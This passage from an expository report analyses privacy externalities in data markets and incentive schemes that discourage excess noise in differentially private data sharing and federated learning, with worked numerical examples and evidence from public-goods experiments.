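The equilibrium also requires everyone to know the others' preferences and how much noise the running total already contains. Li and colleagues have users announce their preferences before the order is drawn at random, and prove that nobody gains by announcing a false one. The noise is harder to measure because a user who sees only the total cannot separate it from the values. If she overestimates the noise, she passes on her own value with less protection than she intended.

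## Can people share too much instead of too little?

This report has so far assumed that a patient who sends an accurate record gives up only her own privacy. Economists who study markets for personal data recognise that data about one person also reveal something about similar people, and many of them conclude that people share too much. Choi, Jeon and Kim (2019), in *Privacy and Personal Data Collection with Information Externalities*, cite MIT students who predicted men's sexual orientation from the sexuality of their Facebook friends. They also cite a genetic study which found that if 2 per cent of a population takes a DNA test, the results can identify nearly everyone else.

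People can share too much, because a person who reveals her record also exposes everyone who resembles her. She has no reason to count that effect on others, just as a patient who adds noise to her record has no reason to count how much worse she makes the average for everyone who relies on it. Ignoring the exposure leads to too much sharing, while ignoring the loss of accuracy leads to too little.

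### What Ana's data reveal about Tom

Suppose Ana and Tom live together, and a company wants to know how unhealthily each of them eats. Their scores follow normal distributions with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the correlation between the scores is 0.8. If Ana reveals a score of 1.5, the company's best guess for Tom rises from 0 to 1.2. The variance around that guess falls from 1 to 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so her data explain 64 per cent of the variance in Tom's score, although he has revealed nothing.

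Suppose complete exposure harms each of them by v, and partial exposure harms them in proportion to the variance explained. If Ana has kept her score private, Tom wants at least v for his. Once she has sold hers, he has only 36 per cent of his privacy left to protect, so he will sell for 0.36v. The same is true of Ana if Tom sells. A company that expects both to sell can therefore get both scores for 0.72v, less than the v it would have to pay one of them to sell alone.

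Suppose full information about one person is worth 1 to the company and v is 2. Selling does more harm than good, but the company pays Ana and Tom 0.72 each and makes a profit of 0.56. They each end up 1.28 worse off. Neither gains by backing out, because whoever refuses still loses 1.28 through the other's data. The company can profitably buy both scores for any v below 2.78, although the trade is harmful overall once v exceeds 1.

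This outcome depends on what Ana and Tom expect each other to do. At a price of 0.72 neither would sell alone, so both refusing is also an equilibrium, and a much better one for them. To be sure of getting any data, the company would have to pay one of them the full v. It would do this if v were below 1.64, because Ana's score is worth 1 to the company for what it reveals about her and 0.64 for what it reveals about Tom. Harmful sharing happens for any v between 1 and 1.64, and between 1.64 and 2.78 it happens only if the two fail to coordinate on refusing.

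*Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) analyses such markets for any number of people and any pattern of correlations, assuming that the company gets the equilibrium it prefers. It uses noisy records that each explain only half the variance in their owner's trait. With two people whose traits have a correlation of 0.8, the price of a record falls from 0.5v to 0.275v when the other person sells too, and the company buys both records as long as v is below 2.16. People often say they value privacy and then give their data away for very little, which is known as the privacy paradox. In this model, a low price is no evidence that people don't care about privacy, because it reflects only the privacy they still have after others sell their data.

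### When closing the market would help

The worst case arises when a worried person resembles a relaxed one. Suppose v is 0.5 for Ana and 10 for Tom. The company buys Ana's score for 0.5, and Tom loses 6.4 without selling anything. The company gains 1.14 and Ana breaks even, so the three together lose 5.26. Tom can't prevent this by getting Ana to agree not to sell, unless he pays her to keep her promise.

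Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the market is efficient if the data of everyone with a v above 1 is uncorrelated with everyone else's. If their data is correlated with that of someone with a v of 1 or less, the market is inefficient once they care enough about privacy. If their data is correlated only with one another's, the market is inefficient for intermediate values of v, as with Ana and Tom at a v of 2.

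Even weak correlations can do a lot of harm when many people are involved. In one example, ten relaxed people have a v of 0.9 and ten worried people have a higher v. The correlation is 0.05 within each group and 0.1 between the groups. Closing the market would then leave people better off overall once the worried group's v is above about 2.2, because the relaxed group gains so little from trading that the harm from a small leak about the worried group outweighs it.

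Competition between platforms does not solve this problem. A second platform can attract people who want to avoid others whose data expose them, but if users split between the two, they lose the benefits of all being in one place. Acemoglu and colleagues show that a tax tailored to each person would work, but the government would need to know how everyone's data are correlated and how much each person cares about privacy. A uniform tax would also stop harmless trades.

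Acemoglu and colleagues propose a trusted mediator who collects everybody's data and removes the correlation with people who refuse to sell. For Ana and Tom, the mediator could pass on Ana's score minus 0.8 times Tom's, which reveals nothing about Tom. They state that the company still learns as much as before about those who sell, but this is true only if everyone sells. A company that knew Ana's score exactly could explain 64 per cent of the variance in Tom's, so protecting Tom means telling the company less about Ana. The mediator's figure explains only 36 per cent of the variance in her score. The scheme guarantees that trading never does more harm than good, but it can block useful sharing. If Ana did not mind the company knowing her score and Tom's v were 1.5, the total gain would be 0.68 in an ordinary market and 0.5 with the mediator.

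### Why consent is not enough

Privacy law usually relies on informed consent, but Choi and colleagues find that a monopoly platform collects too much data even when they assume that consumers understand exactly what they agree to. Someone who stops using the platform still suffers part of the privacy harm, because the remaining users' data reveal things about her. The platform therefore has to compensate its users only for the part they could avoid by leaving.

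In the paper's simplest example, data types range from harmless at 0 to very sensitive at 1, and everyone uses the service. If a person who left would still suffer half the harm, the platform collects data up to twice as sensitive as would be best for society, for instance up to 0.8 instead of 0.4. It also favors data that expose other people over data that expose only their owner, whereas a planner acting for society would be more careful with data that expose others.

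A rule that requires explicit consent for sensitive data may change nothing. The platform can raise its price and offer an equal discount to anyone who agrees. Everyone then agrees, and the platform collects the same data and makes the same profit. Forbidding such discounts helps, and Choi and colleagues note that the EU's data protection law moves in this direction by limiting when platforms can give worse service to people who refuse. But if the spillovers are strong enough, refusing protects people so little that they may consent for a slightly better service, even without a discount. In that case, a ban on collecting some kinds of data may be necessary.

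### Data that help other people

Other people's data can also be useful. In *The economics of social data*, Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan (2022) model an intermediary that buys data from consumers and sells it to a firm, which uses it to set prices. Consumers see the pooled data too, and may learn from it how much they would benefit from the product.

Suppose a new product is worth the same to everyone, but each person has only a rough idea of its value. If many people pool their impressions, both they and the firm learn the true value. Consumers then choose better, but the firm charges them more when the product is worth more. By the paper's formulas, consumers gain overall only if each person's own impression explained less than a quarter of the variance in the product's value. If it explained more than three-quarters, consumers lose more than the firm gains.

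A shared error has the opposite effect. If patients' blood pressure monitors come from one faulty batch and all read too high by the same unknown amount, the average of many readings reveals the fault, so each patient can correct her own. But if their true blood pressures are unrelated, the others' readings alone reveal nothing about hers. Bergemann and colleagues show that an intermediary cannot profit from such data because it has to compensate each person for her full loss of privacy, so useful sharing doesn't happen.

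In the first situation, the intermediary can pay each consumer less for their data as the number of consumers grows. Suppose a thousand consumers each know what a product is worth to them, half of the variation in that value is common to all, and the intermediary passes on only anonymous data. The firm uses the data to set prices, which leaves each consumer worse off by about 0.19 in the model's units. The firm pays the intermediary 0.125 per consumer, and the intermediary pays each consumer less than 0.0004. With ten times as many consumers, each would receive a tenth as much, so the total paid to consumers would hardly change.

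The intermediary prefers anonymous data here because they cost so little to buy. If it sold named data, it would have to pay each consumer for the information only she could reveal. Anonymity prevents the firm from setting personal prices, but it does not protect consumers from the firm's use of what their pooled data reveal about them as a group.

Cheap data can also make a shared estimate more accurate. In *The Privacy Paradox and Optimal Bias-Variance Trade-offs in Data Acquisition*, Liao, Su and colleagues (2021) study an analyst with a limited budget who buys records to estimate a population average. In their setting, people lose some privacy even if they stay off the platform, so more of them join and the analyst can pay less for the same records. Higher turnout matters because those who stay away may differ from the rest. If heavier people avoid a survey of body weight, the average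 comes out too low however many lighter people respond. Liao and colleagues derive the payments that best balance this bias against the variance of the estimate.

### Privacy as a public good

Fairfield and Engel (2015), in *Privacy as a Public Good*, argue that privacy has aspects of a public good. If Ana keeps her data to herself, she also protects Tom, and she can't exclude him from that protection. In this case, people contribute by withholding their data, and the free-rider is the person who sells theirs.

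In an example using the noisy records of Acemoglu and colleagues, v is 1.1 for both Ana and Tom, and the company offers each of them 0.56. The table shows their gains and losses, so higher numbers are better.

| | Tom refuses | Tom sells |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana refuses** | Ana 0, Tom 0 | Ana −0.35, Tom 0.01 |
| **Ana sells** | Ana 0.01, Tom −0.35 | Ana −0.09, Tom −0.09 |

Ana is better off selling whatever Tom does, and the same is true for Tom. So both sell and both lose, which makes this another Prisoner's Dilemma, with the roles of sharing and withholding reversed.

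Fairfield and Engel are fairly optimistic about such dilemmas. In laboratory experiments, groups cooperate much more than standard theory predicts, and communication, framing and sanctions can raise cooperation further. Fairfield and Engel conclude that communities could protect privacy without heavy-handed government intervention. Regan's reply, *Response to Privacy as a Public Good* (2016), calls for a clearer idea of what counts as a group and more attention to the platforms on which groups interact. The definition of a group matters for correlated data. Ana and Tom can talk to each other, but a company may learn about a person from thousands of strangers who resemble her and have no way of making an agreement with her.

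### Platforms that promise privacy

*How Good Are Privacy Guarantees?* (Acemoglu, Fallah and colleagues, 2023) models both effects together. Each user's record is the sum of a part common to everyone, such as how widespread a virus is, and a personal part. Users benefit when the platform learns the common part but are harmed when it learns their personal part. The platform benefits from learning either part.

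Suppose ten users share their records, and the common part and each personal part have a variance of 1. Together, the records explain 91 per cent of the variance in the common part. If the records carry names, they also explain 91 per cent of the variance in each user's personal part, because the platform can subtract its estimate of the common part from that user's record. If the platform shuffles the records so that it can't tell whose is whose, they still explain 91 per cent of the variance in the common part but less than 1 per cent in each personal part. The paper proves that, for any given accuracy, hiding some records at random and shuffling the rest reveals the least in total about individuals.

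Free-riding limits what a platform can demand in this setting. When nine others share, one more record raises the platform's knowledge of the common part from 90 to only about 91 per cent. If full knowledge of the common part is worth 1 to a user, she gains only 0.009 by sharing, so she will not accept a large loss of privacy in return.

The platform can get around this by announcing that it will use nobody's data unless everyone agrees. A user who refuses then loses the whole benefit of 0.91. Suppose that fully exposing her personal part would mean a loss of 0.9 to her. She would agree to share her named record and gain 0.09, whereas shuffling would have given her 0.90. The rule removes free-riding because any one refusal stops the project, but the platform uses it to take away nearly everything she gains from the result.

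Users can be worse off when they value the common estimate more, because they then accept weaker privacy guarantees. Under some conditions, the platform weakens its guarantees so much that the added loss of privacy exceeds the added benefit users get from the estimate. The paper concludes that guarantees chosen by the platform are often insufficient.

### Which effect is stronger?

The ten patients who chose their own noise show how the two effects combine. Each has a privacy cost equal to the square of her precision, and all of them use the average. Suppose that each record also harms every other patient by some fraction of the harm it does to its owner. The patients still choose a precision of 0.171, since nobody counts the harm to others, but the best precision for the group falls. The last column shows what the hospital would have to pay per unit of precision for patients to choose the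 group's best precision.

| Harm to each other patient, compared with harm to the owner | Precision patients choose | Best precision for the group | Payment needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.171 | 0.368 | 0.66 |
| **Half** | 0.171 | 0.209 | 0.19 |
| **Equal** | 0.171 | 0.171 | 0 |

Stronger correlation reduces the problem of excess noise, and in the last row the two effects cancel out. Without payment, identical people who all use the result share too little or, at best, the right amount, because a patient shares a little more only if her own accuracy gain is worth her own loss of privacy. Everybody else gets the same accuracy gain and normally loses no more privacy than she does, since her record reveals at least as much about her as about them.

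Payment can lead people to share too much instead of too little. If the hospital pays 0.4 per unit of precision, the patients choose a precision of 0.27. That is too little if their records reveal nothing about one another, but too much if sharing a record harms each other patient half as much as it harms its owner. Offering a free service in return for data has the same effect, because it rewards the person who shares but not the people her data expose.

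Whether people share too much also depends on who uses the result. Suppose that thirty more people resemble the patients and suffer the same half-sized harm, but have no use for the average. The best precision falls to 0.135, so the patients now share too much even without payment. A company that keeps what it learns deliberately creates this situation, and it has to pay for data because the people who supply them get nothing from the estimate. Differences between people can also lead to too much sharing, when those who worry little about privacy share their data and most of the harm falls on those who worry more.

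Adding contributors strengthens whichever effect a setting favours, whether too little sharing or too much. In a published medical study, each patient's own gain from accuracy shrinks as others join. If a record harms only three of its owner's relatives, each half as much as the owner, and the relatives have no use for the result, the best precision is 1.6 times what patients choose in a group of ten and 7.4 times in a group of a thousand. If every record exposes every other patient half as much as its owner, the ratio never rises above about 1.26, however large the study. In a data market, more contributors push the price of each person's data towards zero, so a large platform can buy records that a small one could not afford.

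## Which rules lead people to add less noise?

Besides paying for more accurate data, the hospital can turn away records that are too noisy, withhold the average from patients who send nothing, or give those patients a less accurate copy. When the ten patients choose their own noise, the average has a variance of 0.585, compared with 0.271 at the social optimum. Some rules close the whole gap, while others close only part of it. Nearly all fail if the hospital can't tell how much noise a patient has added.

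### A minimum precision

Chessa and colleagues studied the mildest rule, in which the analyst sets a minimum precision, η, and each patient may send a record at least that precise or send nothing. The hospital still publishes the average, so patients who send nothing also benefit. Chessa and Loiseau (2017) point out in *On non-monetary incentives for the provision of public goods* that medical surveys often work this way. People can refuse, but those who take part usually have to give a minimum amount of time and information.

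Suppose all n patients send records with precision η. If one of them refuses, the variance rises from 1/(nη) to 1/((n−1)η), an increase of 1/(n(n−1)η). She stays as long as her privacy cost is no greater than that:

c·η^p ≤ 1/(n(n−1)η)

The highest minimum that everyone accepts is therefore

(1/(c·n(n−1)))^(1/(p+1))

For the ten patients, with c equal to 1 and p equal to 2, this is the cube root of 1/90, or 0.223, compared with the 0.171 they choose without the rule. The rule lowers the variance from 0.585 to 0.448 and each patient's total cost from 0.614 to 0.498.

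Patients accept more precision than they would choose because the rule makes each one compare sending her whole record with sending nothing, and most of the precision in that record reduces her privacy only a little. Without the rule, she would stop adding precision when the next bit would lose her as much in privacy as it gained her in accuracy. If c is 0.011 or less, the hospital can demand true readings and get them from all ten patients, whereas on their own they send true readings only if c is 0.005 or less.

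The rule does less for larger groups:

| Patients | Variance with free choice | Variance with the highest accepted minimum | Variance at the social optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10** | 0.585 | 0.448 | 0.271 |
| **100** | 0.271 | 0.215 | 0.0585 |
| **1,000** | 0.126 | 0.100 | 0.0126 |

The minimum closes 44 per cent of the gap for ten patients but only 23 per cent for a thousand. In a large group, it divides the variance by p^(1/(p+1)), which is 1.26 when p is 2 and never more than about 1.32. The percentage falls because free-riding gets worse as the group grows, while the benefit of the minimum stays the same.

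If the hospital sets the minimum precision too high, some patients will refuse to send a record. With a minimum at the optimal precision of 0.368, a patient could cut her cost from 0.407 to 0.302 by refusing while the others complied. Five of the ten would end up refusing, and the variance would be 0.543, barely lower than with no rule. At a minimum of exactly 0.223, patients are indifferent between sending a record and refusing, so Chessa and Loiseau find additional equilibria in which one patient sends nothing. The hospital should therefore set the minimum slightly below 0.223.

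In very small groups, the rule can lead people to add less noise than is best for the group. Two patients would accept a minimum of 0.794, although 0.63 would be best for the pair. Chessa and Loiseau nevertheless aim for the most accurate result that people will support, because medical research also helps future patients, whose gains are not counted in the group's total.

When patients differ, the most worried one limits how high the minimum can go. In the earlier group with five relaxed patients (c of 0.5) and five worried ones (c of 2), everyone accepts a minimum of up to 0.138, nearly twice the 0.074 that the worried patients choose without one. But the relaxed patients cut their own precision from 0.295 to 0.257 because the other records are more precise, so the variance falls only from 0.543 to 0.507.

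Many studies recruit people first and collect their data later. Chessa and colleagues model this as a two-stage game in which patients decide whether to take part, learn who else has agreed, and then choose their precision. Refusing is more tempting here because the others see that a record is missing and partly make up for it. With no minimum precision, if one of the ten refuses, the other nine raise their precision from 0.171 to 0.183, and her cost falls from 0.614 to 0.606. The next patient also benefits from refusing, and in the end only two of the ten take part, which leaves a variance of 1.

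A minimum just under 0.223 prevents this. The patients who take part already send more than they would like, so they don't make up for a missing record, and nobody gains by refusing. Chessa and colleagues prove that the best minimum and the resulting accuracy are the same as when patients decide everything at once.

### One ε for everyone

For groups that keep their results to themselves, Bassily and colleagues analyse a rule that leaves members less freedom. A designer sets a single ε, and each clinic decides only whether to join. It gains from joining a group that will then have n members if

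(σ² + 2/ε²)/n + c·n^α·ε ≤ σ²

When the hundred identical clinics in the earlier example choose ε on their own, they choose 0.159 and each has a cost of 0.82. If the designer sets ε at the planner's 0.737, the variance is 0.047 and each clinic's cost falls to 0.12, which eliminates the gap between the clinics' outcome and the planner's. Even two hundred clinics would all stay in the group at the planner's ε.

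Each clinic still has to expect enough others to join. At an ε of 0.737, the average from five members is too inaccurate to make joining worthwhile, since a member's cost is 1.01, just above the cost of staying out. Joining becomes worthwhile with six members.

A single ε fits less well when clinics differ. In an example from Bassily and colleagues, four clinics have a c of 0.1 and a fifth has a c of 0.4. The best single ε for the five together is 1.71, but at that level the fifth clinic does better to leave. The designer can keep it by adding a little more noise for everyone, since all five stay at any ε from 1 to about 1.62:

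| | Variance | Cost of each relaxed clinic | Cost of the worried clinic | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Clinics choose their own ε** | 0.581 | 0.698 | 0.876 | 3.67 |
| **ε of 1.71, if all five stayed** | 0.337 | 0.508 | 1.021 | 3.05 |
| **ε of 1.71, after the worried clinic leaves** | 0.421 | 0.592 | 1.000 | 3.37 |
| **ε of 1.61, all five stay** | 0.354 | 0.515 | 0.998 | 3.06 |

The concession barely hurts the group, but the worried clinic is still worse off than when it chose its own noise. It gains almost nothing from belonging to the group, while the relaxed clinics get nearly all the benefit.

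In large groups, the constant factor between this rule's result and a planner's can be large. For α below 1/2, Bassily and colleagues show that the total cost is less than (c_max/c_min)^(2/3) times the planner's, where c_max and c_min are the highest and lowest privacy concerns. If the most worried clinic cares eight times as much as the least worried, this limit is 4. If it cares a hundred times as much, the limit is about 22.

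### Why exclusion matters so much

A minimum precision closes less than half of the gap for ten patients, while a fixed ε can close all of it for a hundred clinics. Both rules set how much noise people may add, but they differ in what happens to someone who refuses.

At an ε of 0.737, a clinic in the group of a hundred has a cost of 0.12. If it leaves and the group shuts it out, its cost rises to 1. If the group publishes its average, leaving lowers the clinic's cost to 0.047, because the other 99 records give almost the same accuracy and the clinic no longer loses any privacy. With a published average, about eight of the hundred clinics would contribute at this ε, and the variance would be 0.585 instead of 0.047.

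Exclusion would help the ten patients just as much. If a patient who refused had only her own reading, with a variance of 1, she would accept a required precision of up to about 0.94 instead of 0.223. The hospital could then require the optimal 0.368.

The drawback is that the average stops being a public good, so doctors abroad and patients who fall ill later can't use it. Suppose other clinics could use the hundred clinics' average but can't contribute to it. If there are more than about 113 of these other clinics, publishing the less accurate average from eight contributors leads to a lower total cost than keeping the more accurate one secret.

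The clinics could also add noise to the average they publish. If that noise has a variance of 0.1, anyone outside gets a variance of about 0.147. That is much lower than 1 but still higher than members' loss of 0.12, so all hundred clinics stay.

### Paying with money

Paying the ten patients 0.66 per unit of precision leads them to the social optimum and comes to 0.24 each, and the hospital can still publish the average for everyone. If it charged each patient 0.24 to raise the money, they would all still be better off than without the scheme. But the fee would have to be compulsory, because a patient who could avoid it by staying out would have a cost of 0.302 instead of 0.407. The money therefore has to come from a tax or an outside funder.

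The right payment also depends on how much people care about privacy, and they have reason to exaggerate. Suppose a planner gave each of the five clinics its own ε, based on the privacy concern it reported. The relaxed clinics would get an ε of 2 and the worried one 1.26. A relaxed clinic that pretended to be worried would cut its cost from 0.530 to 0.487 and leave the others worse off. It would gain even more from the false report if the planner also compensated clinics for their privacy costs.

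Xu, Zhang and Huang (2026), in *JSAM*, design payments for federated learning, in which many clients train a shared model without handing over their raw data. The server does not know how sensitive each client is to privacy loss. Before training, it decides how often to select each client, what ε to give them and how much to pay them. It has to decide in advance because each round reveals a little more about a client's data, so the noise must be set for the total number of rounds.

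Earlier schemes select all clients equally often, so they must pay even those who demand the most. Xu and colleagues prove that the server should favour clients who are less sensitive about privacy, and may do best to exclude the most sensitive ones entirely. In tests on two standard image datasets, this raised accuracy by up to 15 per cent compared with equal selection. But because the server selects the less sensitive clients so often, they can end up losing the most privacy in total.

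This saves money but can distort the result, because the model learns mostly from clients who don't mind sharing. Xu and colleagues include the distortion in the server's calculation.

Payments can also cause the excessive sharing seen in data markets. *Multi-Hop Privacy Propagation for Differentially Private Federated Learning in Social Networks* (2025) models a server that announces a reward per unit, and each client then chooses its privacy budget. In one version, clients ignore the risk from other people's sharing.

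### Paying with a better result

A group can also reward accurate data with accurate results. In the example of the ten patients, the hospital could give each patient her own copy of the average and blur the copy of anyone whose record has a precision below 0.368. Suppose it adds noise with a variance of 0.66 for each missing unit of precision. A patient who sends nothing then gets a copy with a variance of 0.55, which is better than having only her own reading but worse than the total cost of 0.407 if she complies. Smaller cuts in precision would also leave her worse off than complying, so all ten comply and the hospital doesn't have to blur any copies.

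*Incentives in Private Collaborative Machine Learning* (Sim, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a scheme of this kind for organisations that train a model together. Each organisation chooses its ε and sends a noisy summary of its data to a mediator. The mediator values the summary by how far it moves the estimate of the model from what it was before any data arrived. A noisier summary moves the estimate less on average, so it is worth less.

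The mediator then sets each organisation's reward using the Shapley value, a game theory method that credits each member with what it adds, on average, to the possible combinations of the others. To reduce a reward, the mediator gives the data less influence on that organisation's copy of the model. The copy ranges from the initial belief alone, when the data has no influence, to the best model available, when the data has full influence. At least one organisation always gets the best model.

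Sim and colleagues chose this form of reward because organisations mostly want a good model, and paying them money can cause legal difficulties. Each organisation's copy is at least as valuable as a model trained on its own noisy summary. This guarantee is weak because an organisation that doesn't take part can train on its own exact data.

The token scheme in Pagoti, Sinha and Sural (2025), *Strategic Incentivization for Locally Differentially Private Federated Learning*, is all or nothing. In each round of training, a client earns tokens according to its ε and must spend a certain number of them to get the updated model. Tokens expire after a few rounds, and a client may not keep training with an old model. The server sets the number required so that a client with an acceptable ε earns exactly enough.

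A client that adds more noise than the acceptable ε requires cannot get the next model and drops out. A client that adds less noise loses privacy and gains almost nothing, because one client's data hardly changes the model. Every client that takes part therefore chooses the acceptable ε. The server doesn't need to know how much each client values its privacy, but it must estimate how much privacy loss clients will accept. Each new round improves the model less than the one before, and clients leave when the improvement is no longer worth the loss of privacy.

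Pagoti and colleagues simulated this with three clients learning to recognise handwritten digits. With the acceptable ε set at 25, all three stopped after round 10, and their accuracy fell sharply. At 17 they stayed until round 42, and at 15 they stayed throughout. In another test, ten clients with an ε of 20 stopped at round 28 when they all trained in every round. When two groups of five took turns, they kept going, because the model had improved more by each group's next turn.

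These thresholds depend on the formulas Pagoti and colleagues chose for the model's value and the clients' privacy costs. The ε values are also very high. At an ε of 15, a result can be over three million times as likely with one record as with another, so the formal guarantee protects clients very little.

### Can anyone check the noise?

On paper, most of these rules bring the ten patients to the optimum:

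| Rule | Variance | Cost per patient | What the hospital has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No rule** | 0.585 | 0.614 | Nothing |
| **Minimum precision, published average** | 0.448 | 0.498 | Turn away noisy records |
| **Required precision, refusers shut out** | 0.271 | 0.407 | Keep the average secret |
| **Blurred copies for less precise records** | 0.271 | 0.407 | Prevent patients from passing on good copies |
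| **Payment of 0.66 per unit of precision** | 0.271 | 0.407, before payment | Find 2.4 in funding |

All four rules also require the hospital to know how much noise each patient has added. Suppose it sets a minimum precision of 0.223, but patients add the noise at home and only have to say that they complied. If the hospital gives all the records equal weight, each patient does best by secretly cutting her precision to 0.171. The variance is then 0.585, the same as without a rule. The hundred clinics would likewise agree to an ε of 0.737, secretly use 0.159, and end up with a variance of 0.80 instead of 0.047.

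Some designers assume that people report their noise honestly. Pagoti and colleagues argue that clients won't overstate their ε, which would mean claiming to add less noise than they do, because tokens aren't money and extra noise would make the model worse for the clients too. But their analysis assumes that a single client's extra accuracy doesn't affect the model's value. If so, a single client's extra noise probably does little harm either, and a client that lies keeps both its privacy and its access to the model. Sim and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme neither checks the declared noise nor gives organisations a reason to declare it truthfully, and they suggest legal contracts and trusted data-sharing platforms.

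Gast and colleagues suggest having the hospital's database add the noise each patient has chosen. This removes the problem, but only for patients who trust the database with their true readings. For those who don't, Bassily and colleagues point to zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that lets patients prove they followed the agreed procedure without revealing their data. Such a proof can show that a patient added the agreed noise, but not that they started from their true reading.

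The hospital could also look for suspicious records, but it can learn very little about the noise from a single reading. At a precision of 0.223, a reading has a standard deviation of 2.1. If the noise follows a normal distribution and the hospital rejects readings more than two standard deviations from the average, it would reject about one honest patient in twenty. A patient who had secretly cut her precision to 0.05 would still pass about two times in three.

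Checking works much better for organisations that supply many records, because the spread of a thousand values gives a quite accurate estimate of their noise. *Buying Data of Unknown Quality* (2026) analyses an auction in which sellers declare the quality of their data and the buyer checks it against the samples it receives. With few samples, a seller may gain by slightly overstating quality to improve its chances of winning, or by understating it to avoid failing the check. Both distortions vanish as the number of samples grows.

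Another approach works without the server ever learning how much noise each client adds. In *Regulating Clients' Noise Adding in Federated Learning without Verification*, Hong and Duan (2023) propose charging each client in proportion to the squared distance between what it sends and the average of what all clients send. Noisier contributions tend to lie further from the average, so a client that adds more noise can expect to pay more. Each client also gets a fixed refund that makes the expected charges balance out. Hong and Duan prove that the price of anarchy has no upper limit without the charge, and that with it the clients reach the social optimum if the server knows how sensitive each of them is to privacy loss. They also extend the scheme to clients who report their own sensitivity, giving them an incentive to report it truthfully.

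For the ten patients, the right charge is 0.11 per unit of squared distance. Raising the variance of a record by 1 then adds 0.09 to the expected charge, equal to the harm it does to the other nine. Everyone chooses a precision of 0.368, pays 0.27 on average and gets 0.27 back. With normally distributed noise, however, about one in twenty patients would pay more than 1.04 by chance, and so lose more than 0.77 after the refund. The rule also works only if patients who stay out to avoid the charge cannot read the published average.

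Payments can reward agreement between people's reports instead of penalising distance between them. In *Buying Private Data without Verification* (2014), each person reports whether she has some trait, and her payment depends on how well her answer predicts the answers of others. Suppose people with an illness expect 40 per cent of the others to have it, while healthy people expect 30 per cent. By the paper's formulas, a truthful answer earns 0.505 on average and a false one 0.485, if everyone else is truthful. This advantage is twice the square of the difference between the two expectations, so it shrinks quickly as they get closer and disappears if a person's own data tell her nothing about other people. The buyer would have to scale up the payments considerably to outweigh a serious loss of privacy. *A Survey of Data Pricing for Data Marketplaces* (2023) describes related schemes for people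 who don't trust the buyer and add noise to their data before selling it.

Rules that compare people with one another have a weakness that Hong and Duan's model leaves out, because its clients can choose only how much noise to add. A patient who knows that most people with her disease have a blood pressure of around 140 could send 140 without measuring anything. She would reveal nothing about herself and pay a lower charge than patients who sent honest readings with the right amount of noise. If all ten did the same, nobody would pay anything, and the hospital would learn only what the patients already believed.

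## Do people behave as the models predict?

The models assume that contributors care only about their own privacy and how useful the average is to them, and that they can work out how much noise is best for them. Economists have tested the assumption of selfishness in laboratory experiments since the 1980s, though with money instead of data. There is less evidence on how people make privacy decisions, and hardly any of it comes from people who choose how much noise to add to their own data.

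### Giving money to a group fund

Most of these experiments use the standard public-goods game with a common fund, in which a selfish player gives nothing. Menietti, Recalde and Vesterlund describe a typical run in *Charitable Giving in the Laboratory*. Forty people played eleven rounds in groups of four, with new groups each round. Each player had $8 per round. The experimenters doubled the money in the fund and split it equally among the group. In the first round players gave about half their money on average, and 20 per cent gave nothing. By the last round 70 per cent gave nothing.

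Some people keep giving even after many rounds. In a 27-round game analysed in *Empirically testing a relationship between cooperation and the prime numbers*, the average gift fell from 6.53 tokens to 1.07, but 21 per cent of players still gave something in the last round.

Free-riding therefore takes time to develop. A patient who sends one reading to one study is like a first-round player, so the models may be too pessimistic about her. The models may suit federated learning better, since its clients send an update in every round and have time to learn what they would gain by free-riding.

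One explanation for the decline is conditional cooperation, which means giving more when others give more. In 2001 Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr introduced a way to measure it by asking each player how much she would give for every possible average gift from the others. Thöni and Volk (2018), in *Conditional Cooperation*, combined 17 replications covering more than 7,000 individual observations. Conditional cooperation was the most common pattern and free-riding was frequent, but very few people gave the same positive amount whatever the others did. Conditional cooperators cut their gifts when they see others giving less than they do, which pulls the average down.

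A selfish patient in the noise-choosing game adds more noise when the others' records become more precise. A conditional cooperator would add less, so an agreement to send more accurate readings might hold among such people. But they would have to know how much noise the others were adding, and a few very noisy records could lead the rest to add more and more noise.

The other explanation is that many players misunderstand the game at first and give less as they learn how to earn more. When people play against computers, which gain nothing from a gift, about half of the people still behave like conditional cooperators, giving more when the others give more. *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* reports that gifts fell fastest when players could see their own earnings, whether or not they also saw what others gave. *Payoff-based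 learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation* finds that learning from earnings best explains how fast gifts fell in 237 published games.

Economists still disagree about how common this confusion is. Wang and colleagues made players pass a quiz before starting, and then found that only 2.5 to 4 per cent misunderstood the game. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, reply that in one of the two studies 74 per cent of players passed the quiz and then got another comprehension question wrong.

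If patients are conditional cooperators, a hospital that wants less noise should tell them how accurate the other records are. If they are mostly confused about their incentives, a clearer explanation could lead them to add more noise.

### When the selfish choice is not zero

In the standard public-goods game, a selfish player gives the minimum allowed, so every mistake looks like generosity. In the noise-choosing game, a patient can mistakenly add too much or too little noise. Economists have also run public-goods games where players can err in both directions.

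In most of the models the payoffs follow a smooth curve, as they do for the ten patients. Menietti, Recalde and Vesterlund report that players in such games typically make the predicted choice no more than a third of the time. In several of these games, players gave about half of their money on average, whether the predicted share was 20, 25, 35 or 50 per cent.

Smooth curves may encourage this because small mistakes near the equilibrium barely raise a patient's total cost. If one of the ten patients sends a precision of 0.25 instead of 0.171, her total cost rises only from 0.614 to 0.622. Even if she sends the group's optimal 0.368 while everyone else free-rides, it rises to just 0.660. Real patients could therefore choose noise levels quite different from the predicted one without noticing any harm.

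Players match the prediction more often when the payoffs consist of straight segments, which are easier to read. Menietti and colleagues pooled games of this type and found the predicted choice 70 per cent of the time in groups of two, and 51 to 59 per cent in groups of four. In the larger groups, when the selfish choice was 3 out of 10, players gave 4.1 on average, and when it was 7 they gave 6.7. Generosity can't be the whole explanation, because in the second case they gave slightly less than the selfish choice. Mistakes pulled the average towards the middle of the range. If a hospital let patients set their noise with a slider, the slider's range might therefore affect the accuracy of the average.

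The noise models also predict that each person contributes less as the group grows. Isaac et al., in *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, ran games with 4 to 100 players and found that larger groups do not necessarily provide less. This is only weak evidence against the noise models, because an experimenter can keep a player's return on each dollar put into the group fund constant as the group grows, while a patient's own gain from sending a more precise record shrinks.

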